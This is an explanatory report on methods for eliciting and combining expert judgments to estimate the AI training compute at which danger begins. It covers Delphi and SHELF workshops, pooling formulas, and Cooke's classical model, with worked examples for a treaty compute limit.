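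Averaging corrected most of the overconfidence. When Hemming and colleagues combined the nine experts' probability distributions with equal weights, the resulting 90% intervals contained the truth for 13 of the 14 questions, or 93%. Individual experts' intervals were too narrow and lay in different places, and the combined interval was wide enough to cover many of them. It was about twice as wide as a typical expert's, so it was better calibrated but less precise. This correction also depends on the experts making different mistakes. If they all place the compute at which AI becomes dangerous too close to that of the models they know, the average will be too close as well.

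Discussion improved the individual experts' estimates more than the combined ones. In the second round, eight of the nine experts gave intervals that contained the true value more often, typically for two or three more questions, and seven gave best guesses that were closer to the truth on average. Six of the nine still failed a statistical test of their accuracy. The combined intervals contained 13 of the 14 true values both before and after the discussion, and the combined best guesses improved only slightly.

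This is some evidence that discussion can move people towards the truth, but it comes from nine men and 14 questions, most of them about past events. Hemming and colleagues note that researchers still disagree on whether discussion generally improves or degrades judgments. Discussion had other benefits in their study. It showed that one question had two equally valid meanings, so the team split it in two. The experts also named more than 200 factors that could raise or lower the losses, so later readers can see what the estimates were based on.

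### Two groups, two conclusions

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company, depending on the ability of the AI model that helps it. They work mainly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that develops methods for managing AI risks. To describe ability, they used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions whose organisers had recorded the fastest human team's time on each puzzle. They picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

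For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the criminals' probability of success. They knew that forecasters in another study had put the probability without AI at 25%. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for the final estimate.

The experts put the probability of success at 30% to 35% with the language models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two separate groups that came to different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles do not capture.

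The individual estimates for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, show what the discussion did.

| | First estimates | Final estimates | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% | 33.0% |

The estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A's average moved closer to the true probability only if that probability is above 55%, and Group B's only if it is below about 33%. Both cannot be the case, so at least one group's average did not move closer to the truth, even though discussion increased agreement within both groups.

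These figures come from five people, because two experts left early and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The participants pointed out that working from easy to hard puzzles tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B went from 75% to 30% after the discussion, while the other two stayed near 25%. This change is harder to interpret because the published table doesn't include a reason for it. The expert may have realised they had misunderstood the question, or may have given in to the majority.

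SaferAI and its partners then extended the approach from one step of an attack to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the models, with a facilitated discussion between rounds. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale.

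The human experts differed much more on quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. They also differed more as the assumed AI became more capable. Danger-onset compute has no upper limit and probably concerns models more capable than today's, so organisers should expect wide disagreement for both reasons. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine attack models, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

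A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail and reports that one attack model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To check whether experts pay attention, the researchers gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve estimates of attack probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. They tested only one person, but the check takes little effort, and few elicitations include one.

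### From compute to capability

Studies of this kind connect a level of capability to a level of risk, but setting a compute limit also requires an estimate of how much training compute produces that capability. A government could know that a model able to solve four-hour hacking puzzles would be dangerous and still not know how much compute it takes to train one.

The two halves fit together as follows. Let c be an amount of training compute, and let k stand for a capability level, such as the hardest puzzle a model can solve. Then

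probability of danger at c = sum over all levels k of P(level k, given c) × P(danger, given level k)

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it raises the criminals' chance of success from 25% to at least 50%. An expert gives a model at the five-hour level a 60% chance of being dangerous, a model at the two-hour level a 10% chance, and a weaker model no chance. She also thinks a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has a 30% chance of reaching the five-hour level and a 50% chance of reaching only the two-hour level. Her probability of danger at 10^27 FLOP is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 23%. Repeating the calculation for other amounts of compute gives her whole curve for danger-onset compute.

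The probabilities that link compute to capability would have to come from data on past models and from expert judgment about larger ones. The data would need to pair each model's training compute with its score on a test that all the models took, but the developers of 2026's leading closed models do not publish their compute. The analyst would also have to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Because algorithms improve quickly, a chart that mixes models from 2024 and 2026 would make compute look less important than it is.

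Both halves must also refer to the same kind of model. A small model trained only on hacking puzzles might reach the five-hour level without the broader skills the experts had in mind. Murray and colleagues encourage their experts to infer what else a model could do if it solved a given task. That inference becomes unreliable when developers can raise the test score without improving the model's other skills.

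A more basic limit is that a test can't measure ability beyond its hardest task. If the danger begins with a model that can replace an AI company's research staff, a model that solves every puzzle in Cybench may still be far less capable than that. The experts would then have to use a test with harder tasks or estimate the compute for the dangerous capability directly.

### Language models as panelists

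Human panels are slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing all the members with language models. They gave a model five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence specialist, and had it answer separately in each. The same model acted as mediator and summarised the answers and reasons without saying which panelist gave them. The panelists then revised their estimates.

The researchers tested accuracy with numbers they could look up. They withheld one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and had a panel predict it, in a single round, from other agents' results. On three sets of tasks, panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' predictions also depended on the evidence provided. On Cybench, they had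 no useful relation to the results when the names of agents and tasks were hidden, but followed them closely when the names were visible.

These are good results for filling a gap between known numbers, but extrapolation went less well. On one of the task sets, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimating the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous would probably require the same kind of extrapolation, to models larger than any that exist.

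Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups were almost 17 points apart. This shows that the model's reasoning can resemble that of some experts, but not that those experts are right. In a study of how much ice sheets will add to sea level, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' median of 120 millimetres.

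The language models' agreement deserves little trust. In the repeat of the attack study, the difference between two roles played by the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points in the first round to 0.5 after the mediator's summary, while the difference between models playing the same role fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. An organiser who looked only at the final answers of one panel would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. The panelists' own ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at first-round answers and at disagreement between models.

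Language models may be more useful for testing a question before it goes to people. A briefing in the attack study stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay $550,000. Experts had to estimate the amount paid, but four of the five panelists from each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Human experts could have made the same mistake, and testing the question on models first would have revealed it within a day.

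### Two rounds on danger-onset compute

A Delphi study of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous could start from the written-out question about a model that replaces an AI company's research staff. Sixteen experts would work in two groups of eight that do not communicate until the end. Each group would include people who have trained large models, people who measure algorithmic progress, and people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

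The briefing contains the question and its definitions, the training compute and test results of past models with their margins of error, and estimates of how much extra compute would match the gains from better algorithms and added tools. It also gives the best reasons for expecting a low answer and a high one. It leaves out the compute limits in draft treaties and earlier guesses at the answer, since experts may anchor on those numbers. The experts also answer a few practice questions with known answers, to see how often their ranges miss the truth. The organisers withhold those answers until everyone has replied.

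In the first round, each expert answers the four IDEA questions in powers of ten and separately gives the probability that no amount of compute would suffice. Experts also state on the form the assumptions behind their answers, including by what factor compute would have to increase to match the effect of the added tools, and what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could already do and would still lack.

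A week later, each group receives a chart of all its members' ranges, without names. With it come the reasons for higher and lower values, the members' assumptions side by side, and the organisers' rulings on any wording that people understood differently. The organisers leave out the group median because, according to Lorenz and Fritz, the human experts in the attack study moved towards their panel's average without mentioning it in their reasons. Members can still see roughly where the middle of the chart lies, so this weakens the pull towards the average but doesn't remove it.

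After a discussion, the experts revise their estimates in private and write down what changed their minds. Suppose one expert lowers her best guess from 10^30 to 10^28 FLOP because she had overlooked that the team may add tools after training. Correcting that oversight would count as learning, but it explains a drop only to 10^29, because she wrote in the first round that tools are worth ten times the compute. The facilitator should ask what accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

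Another expert raises his guess from 10^26 to 10^27 after an engineer tells him that a method he was counting on stopped working in larger training runs. He has learned something if the engineer's claim is true, which the organisers can check. Other experts who relied on the same method should also raise their guesses, or explain why not. An expert who keeps her best guess but widens her range may have learned something too, since most experts start with ranges that are too narrow.

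An expert may raise his estimate from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP because the others seem to know more. That can be reasonable, but his new answer mostly repeats theirs, so the organisers shouldn't count it as further support for 10^27. They can recognise such cases only if they keep the first-round answers and publish them with the final ones.

The study ends after the second round, whether or not the experts agree. If the two groups started with similar estimates but finished far apart, as they might after hearing different arguments, the organisers report both distributions and the arguments that led to the difference. A single average would hide that the result depended on who took part in each discussion.

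## Combining answers: SHELF workshops and pooling formulas

A Delphi study can end with a different probability distribution from each expert, but a government setting a training limit needs a single one. The organisers can ask the experts to agree on a distribution together, or combine their individual distributions with a formula.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a widely used procedure for reaching agreement. It is a package of documents, templates and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), O'Hagan explains it with the example of a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. Five experts met for a day to estimate, among other things, how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

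### From a dossier to a curve

Before the workshop, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* has the experts review the dossier in advance and point out missing studies. This is meant to reduce availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. Without the dossier, an engineer at an AI company might think mainly of the last model she trained.

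Ideally, four to eight experts attend. They agree on the exact definition of the quantity, practise on a different quantity, and then privately write down the lowest and highest values they find plausible. The facilitator tells them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside these limits. For example, an expert whose lower limit is 10^25 FLOP might imagine hearing that a team succeeded with 9 × 10^24. Her first thought should be that the report is wrong. If she would believe it, she should lower the limit.

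SHELF doesn't attach a probability to these limits, and an experiment with people on one of O'Hagan's training courses suggests why. He asked them to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport and give an upper limit for the journey time. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but people who are asked for a 95% limit may simply give a value that feels safe.

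As in IDEA, experts consider the extremes first by setting limits, but the spread of the distribution comes from easier judgments. Each expert gives a median and then two quartiles, which split the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. An expert with a median of 10^28 FLOP and a lower quartile of 10^27 thinks a value below 10^27 is as likely as one between 10^27 and 10^28. Software then fits a curve to each expert's answers.

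The experts now see one another's answers for the first time and discuss why they differ, referring to the dossier where they can. Even a long discussion will not bring them to the same beliefs, so under SHELF they have to say what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their answers and hearing their arguments. Such an observer would not agree completely with any one expert, but would give more weight to the better arguments. O'Hagan recommends that the facilitator now choose three values and ask for the observer's probabilities, because experts who have to give a median again tend to haggle over a compromise between their own medians.

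SHELF also allows the group to answer in quartiles, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose a workshop on danger-onset compute concludes that the observer's median would be 10^28 FLOP and the quartiles 10^27 and 10^29, assuming that some amount of compute suffices. The analyst fits a normal curve to the exponents. In any normal curve, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median and the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below it, so

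standard deviation = 1 ÷ 0.674 ≈ 1.48

5% quantile = 28 − 1.645 × 1.48 ≈ 25.56

As 10^25.56 is about 3.6 × 10^25, less than twice the compute used to train GPT-4, the facilitator asks whether the group accepts a 1-in-20 chance that a training run of that size would suffice. The same curve implies a 19% chance for a run the size of Grok 4's. The experts might accept both figures, because the question assumes the team has better algorithms than the developers of those models had. If they reject either figure, they revise the quartiles or choose a curve with a shorter lower tail.

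This check is especially important for a treaty, because quartiles only weakly constrain the tails. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal curve but fits the same median and quartiles exactly. Its 5% quantile is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1% quantile is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the normal curve and about 10^22 under the Student-t, a 300-fold difference that comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

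The final curve in the health workshop put zero probability on a fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. The experts knew this was not strictly realistic, but thought they could ignore the possibility. A group advising a government that will accept only a 1% risk can't ignore such unlikely outcomes, and should judge the low tail directly.

### Dominance and groupthink

SHELF workshops lack the anonymity that keeps the most senior or talkative member from dominating a Delphi panel. Like-minded members may also dominate a meeting together, and the wish for consensus can make a group overconfident, a form of groupthink.

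SHELF has several safeguards besides the private first answers. The organisers avoid inviting anyone who is likely to defer to another participant. The facilitator brings in quieter members, stops people from repeating themselves, and bears in mind that an argument doesn't become twice as strong when two people make it. If the final distribution is narrower than the first answers suggest and the discussion doesn't explain why, the facilitator should suspect groupthink. Outsiders can check the process using a written record that doesn't attach names to opinions.

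These safeguards depend on the facilitator. In the health workshop, four of the five experts had privately given at least a 25% chance to a rise of more than 4%, yet the group settled on 20%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for keeping this figure when it was questioned. But the record omits those reasons, and he concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the judgment was defensible.

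O'Hagan also advises against inviting people with very firm opinions, who can submit their views in writing instead. In many fields this would exclude one or two stubborn people, but on the dangers of AI it might exclude well-informed people at both extremes, and the rest would agree partly because those people were missing. He reports that his groups have never failed to agree on the impartial observer's distribution. That makes SHELF practical, but if every workshop ends in agreement, a government can learn little from the agreement about how divided the experts were.

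There is little evidence on how well the whole procedure works. A proper comparison would randomly assign many experts to different procedures and repeat this for many questions whose answers later became known. Researchers have considered this impractical. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports a much smaller study. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then together in a SHELF workshop. Williams and colleagues also combined the individual answers by formula, once with equal weights and once with weights from Cooke's classical model.

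| | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Error score of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Equal weights | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Cooke's weights | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| SHELF workshop | 34.9 | 18.8 |

The workshop did best on the logarithmic score, which rewards a distribution for giving high probability to values near the truth. Its advantage may have come from clearing up a misunderstanding about the scale. On the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people rather than percentages, one specialist's answers differed greatly from the others' but moved closer during the discussion. The group also had the advantage of answering every question a second time.

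Williams and colleagues checked whether anyone had dominated the workshop by comparing the errors of its medians with each specialist's errors. The medians' errors correlated strongly with those of two specialists (0.80 and 0.86) but not with those of the third (−0.14), so the researchers inferred that no one person had dominated. The pattern would be the same if two like-minded specialists had overruled the third. The third was the least accurate, so overruling them would have done little harm, but nobody could know that on a question without a known answer.

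The study also shows that discussion can take a group beyond the range of its members' individual probabilities, which a weighted average cannot do. For two of the quantities needed to plan the clinical trial, the specialists re-examined published data on the existing diagnostic test and then put more probability on low values than any of them had alone.

### Three formulas

Combining answers with a formula spares the experts the pressures of a meeting, and the analyst can commit to the formula in advance. Choosing the formula still requires judgment. O'Hagan cites a 1985 paper in which French proposed two reasonable consistency requirements and reported that no fixed formula satisfies both.

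In each formula below, expert i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The weights may be equal or, as in Cooke's classical model, depend on the experts' performance on test questions.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each amount of compute:

F(c) = w₁F₁(c) + … + wₙFₙ(c)

Here Fᵢ(c) is expert i's probability that AI becomes dangerous at a training compute of at most c. If one of two equally weighted experts gives a 20% chance that this happens by 10^26 FLOP and the other gives 0%, the pooled probability is 10%.

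Quantile averaging takes the average of the experts' values at each probability:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Qᵢ(p) is the exponent of expert i's quantile at probability p. If two experts' 10% quantiles are 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, the combined 10% quantile is 10^27 FLOP. On a chart with compute along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally.

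The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probability densities:

f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The density fᵢ(x) is the height of expert i's bell curve at the exponent x, and k is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Because the formula is a product, a value gets a high probability only if every expert finds it reasonably plausible. As Williams and colleagues point out, a single expert who gives a value zero probability rules it out for the whole group.

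### Two camps

Suppose half of a panel thinks that somewhat larger training runs with current methods will be enough to produce the dangerous capability, and the other half thinks the task is far harder. Real panels on AI risk can divide just as sharply. The low camp's distribution for the exponent is a normal curve with a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The high camp's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With equal weights, the formulas give these results in FLOP:

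| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low camp alone | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| High camp alone | 1.2 × 10^28 | 10^30 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Linear pool | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^31 |
| Quantile averaging | 9 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |

The linear pool adds the two camps' curves at half their height, so the result has two peaks. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the low camp gives about a 20% chance that the danger has begun and the high camp gives less than 1%, which averages to 10%. The low end of the pool therefore depends almost entirely on the low camp's estimates and its share of the panel. The 10% quantile would rise to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the low camp made up a quarter of the panel, and to 9 × 10^26 if it made up a tenth. When all experts have equal weight, the people who choose the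 panel therefore have some control over the limit.

Quantile averaging merges the two camps' estimates into one normal curve with a mean of 28.25 and a standard deviation of 1, in log10 FLOP. This curve assigns a 37% probability to values between 10^27.5 and 10^28.5 FLOP, although the low camp assigns that range 2% and the high camp 11%. A limit of 9 × 10^26 FLOP carries a 10% risk under the merged curve, compared with 83% under the low camp's estimate and 2% under the high camp's.

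Averaging the two 10% quantiles in FLOP instead of averaging their exponents would give 6 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas the linear and logarithmic pools give the same result on either scale.

The logarithmic pool produces a normal curve with a mean of 26.85 and a standard deviation of 0.67. When the experts' curves are normal, each expert's influence on the mean is inversely proportional to the square of their standard deviation. The low camp's standard deviation is a third of the high camp's, so the low camp counts nine times as much. The pool gives less than a 0.1% chance to a value above 10^29, although half of the panel thinks one is 75% likely.

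The logarithmic pool's 10% quantile is close to the linear pool's only by coincidence. Suppose the low camp became less certain, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5. The camp's 10% quantile would fall from 7 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The linear pool's would fall to 1.7 × 10^25, but the logarithmic pool's would rise to 2 × 10^26. A government using the logarithmic pool would therefore permit larger training runs because the more worried half of its experts had become less certain.

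### Disagreement as information or as noise

Ideally, analysts would choose a formula by its past accuracy, but that requires questions whose answers are already known. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose without them, using epidemic forecasts as its example. The linear pool suits experts who describe different possible worlds, one of which may be the real one. Quantile averaging suits experts who are all trying to describe the same distribution and differ only through random error, which averaging should cancel out.

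The second description might fit ten engineers who extrapolate the same data and get slightly different answers. It doesn't fit the two camps, because they disagree about how the capability arises. Neither camp's theory implies that danger is likely to begin around 10^28 FLOP.

The linear pool has a mathematical drawback too, because it produces too wide a distribution when every expert is well calibrated but their distributions differ. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, though, and then the extra width helps. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) partly attributes the linear pool's success to this. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise that averages the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal, but analysts would have to guess the angle because there are no settled cases to estimate it from.

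Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call quantile averaging a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, quantile averaging gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely. On test questions with known answers from 49 expert studies, they found that the median of an equally weighted linear pool was 29% closer to the truth overall than the simple average of the experts' medians.

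That figure may not carry over to danger-onset compute. To explain the difference, Cooke and colleagues use two experts with medians of 1 and 9 and equally wide distributions on a logarithmic scale. The average of the medians is 5, while the median of the linear pool is 3. Averaging the exponents instead also gives 3, so some of the advantage they found may come from the scale.

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term predictions of COVID-19, where individual models were more overconfident, the best method was a linear pool that left out extreme values. In economics, the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports Busetti's 2017 finding that quantile averaging did better than either pool when the individual forecasts had large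 biases. Estimating danger-onset compute is more like long-term disease forecasting, since the experts must extrapolate a long way and get no regular feedback.

Leaving out extreme values protects a forecast against a few careless answers, but it would be risky here because it can also remove a well-argued minority warning. The most drastic version takes the median of the experts' probabilities at each amount of compute. If three of ten experts were in the low camp and seven in the high camp, the median would reflect only the high camp's answers. The 10% quantile would then be 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, compared with 1.8 × 10^26 under the ordinary linear pool.

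Quantile averaging also fails at the 90% level when an expert sees more than a 10% chance that no amount of compute would make AI dangerous, because she then has no 90% quantile. The linear pool still works in this case, since it averages the experts' probabilities that no amount would.

For a compute limit, the linear pool therefore seems the best default among the three formulas. It keeps the low camp's warning, doesn't depend on the scale, and can accommodate experts who doubt that any amount is enough. Its drawback is that it can produce a very wide distribution. In the example, the pool's 10% and 90% quantiles are more than five orders of magnitude apart. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) warn in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that combining a diverse group's answers can leave so much uncertainty that the result is uninformative. A government that needs only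 the low end can tolerate this better than one that wants a best guess.

### One number or two

A single distribution can misrepresent a panel even when the pooling formula is reasonable. In the example, the linear pool's median is 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, but the low camp is 96% sure the true value is lower and the high camp is 96% sure it is higher. Reporting that median as "the experts' central estimate" would describe a belief that hardly anyone on the panel holds. Williams and colleagues note that experts split between two main hypotheses may prefer to produce two distributions.

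A treaty can contain only one limit. If analysts hand over two distributions, the negotiators still have to combine them, and may instead pick the one that suits their government. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, which deals with estimates of how long patients live, says that decision makers can sometimes work with separate distributions but often need a single one for a larger analysis.

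SHELF's extension method lets experts produce one distribution that still shows their disagreement. According to the SHELF website, a group can first give probabilities to a small number of cases, then a distribution for each case, which together produce a result with several peaks. The experts could define one case in which current methods are enough and another in which some major obstacle remains. If they agreed that the impartial observer would give the first case 30%, and used the two camps' curves for the two cases, the 10% quantile would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The arithmetic is the same as for a linear pool, but the experts set the weights by judging the strength of the arguments rather than by counting the people in each camp.

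If the experts can't agree on such a weight, the organisers can report each camp's probability that a training run within a proposed limit would be enough to produce the dangerous capability.

| Proposed limit | Risk according to the low camp | Risk according to the high camp | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 84% | 2% | 43% |

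The first row is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the tails of the normal curves. If both camps stand by it after the facilitator has challenged them, a government can propose 10^25 without deciding which camp is right. To propose 10^27, it would have to explain why it was discounting half of its panel.

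## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested performance

Cooke's classical model tests experts on questions with known answers, then combines their estimates in a linear pool weighted by their scores. The scores give a government a reason to discount some of its panel. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the model in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it for nuclear accidents, food-borne diseases and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. "Classical" refers to classical statistics, because the model treats each expert as a hypothesis that the data may support or contradict.

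The test consists of seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. A good source is an official report due to appear shortly after the elicitation. Experts state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question and for the target question. The seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, point to studies in which performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on professional ones.

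### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, in the long run 5% of the truths will fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. The analyst counts where the truths actually fell and compares the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with the expected shares p₁ to p₄:

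I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This quantity, the relative information, is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For N seed questions,

calibration score = 1 − G(2N × I(s, p))

where G is the chi-squared distribution function with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value. It gives the approximate probability that an expert whose quantiles were all correct would, by bad luck, miss the expected shares by at least this much.

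Suppose Anna answers ten seed questions. One true answer falls below her 5% quantile, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above her 95% quantile. Her relative information is 0.044, so 2N × I is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83. No one can score higher on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true answer in each outer interval. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

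Ben's counts are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Half of the true values exceeded his upper limits, though he had given each limit only a 5% chance of being too low. His relative information is 0.867, so 2N × I is 17.3 and his score is 0.0006.

The score falls steeply between these two cases, as the formula shows for other possible results on ten seeds:

| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
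|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.0006 |

The classical model changes only the weight given to Ben's estimates. It does not move them upwards to correct for his errors, which all have the same direction. An expert with the reverse counts, 5, 3, 2 and 0, would get the same score.

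Cooke and colleagues report that only 133 of the 516 experts in studies from 2006 to 2019 passed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical accuracy. In most panels, the best expert's score was at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

### The information score

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over a background range. The analyst starts with the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed question, the true value, then usually extends it by 10% at each end to get this range.

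Hanea and Nane advise using a log-uniform background distribution, which is spread evenly over the exponents, when the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude. This will usually be the case for training compute.

The score for one question is

information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the expert's four intervals cover. Suppose Anna's quantiles for danger-onset compute are 10^27, 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP, and Ben's are 10^26, 10^26.5 and 10^27. Their exponents run from 26 to 31, so the background range runs from 25.5 to 31.5. Anna's intervals cover 25%, 33%, 33% and 8% of it, which gives her an information score of 0.16. Ben packs 90% of his probability into a sixth of the range and scores 1.36.

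An expert's information score also depends on the other experts' estimates. If a third expert named 10^40 FLOP, the background range would widen, and Anna's and Ben's scores would rise even though neither had changed their estimates.

### From scores to weights

Each expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off, and otherwise 0

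Anna's product is 0.83 × 0.16, or about 0.14, and Ben's is 0.0006 × 1.36, or about 0.0008. Even without a cut-off, Anna would get 99.4% of the weight. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it varies by orders of magnitude. Hanea and Nane plotted the information scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and all of them lay between 0.25 and 3.81.

This example uses item weights, which depend on each expert's information score for the target question itself. An expert who feels unsure about a question can lower her weight on it by giving a wider range. Global weights instead use her average information score over the seed questions, so her weight is the same for every question.

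The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) shows that with a cut-off, the weights act as a proper scoring rule over a large number of questions, meaning that experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. The proof therefore gives no firm assurance for ten questions.

To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, drops everyone who scored lower, and pools the rest. The analyst then scores each pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert's, and keeps the cut-off that yields the highest product of calibration and information. Choosing the weights directly to maximize this product would raise it further. But according to Cooke, weights chosen that way generally don't reflect how well each expert did, and they would tempt experts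 to skew their answers.

Suppose the procedure excludes Ben, as a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would. The table shows the resulting estimates of danger-onset compute in FLOP.

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 1.7 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 |
| Ben alone | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Equal weights | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^30 |
| Performance weights, no cut-off | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 |
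| Performance weights, Ben excluded | 1.7 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 |

A government that accepts a 10% risk would permit training runs twelve times as large under performance weights as under equal weights. If Anna had failed the test and Ben had passed it, the limit would have been 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The method doesn't inherently favour caution, and the experts' answers to the ten seed questions can affect the limit more than their knowledge of AI does.

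### Performance on questions left out of the test

Performance weights nearly always look good on the seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in all but one study.

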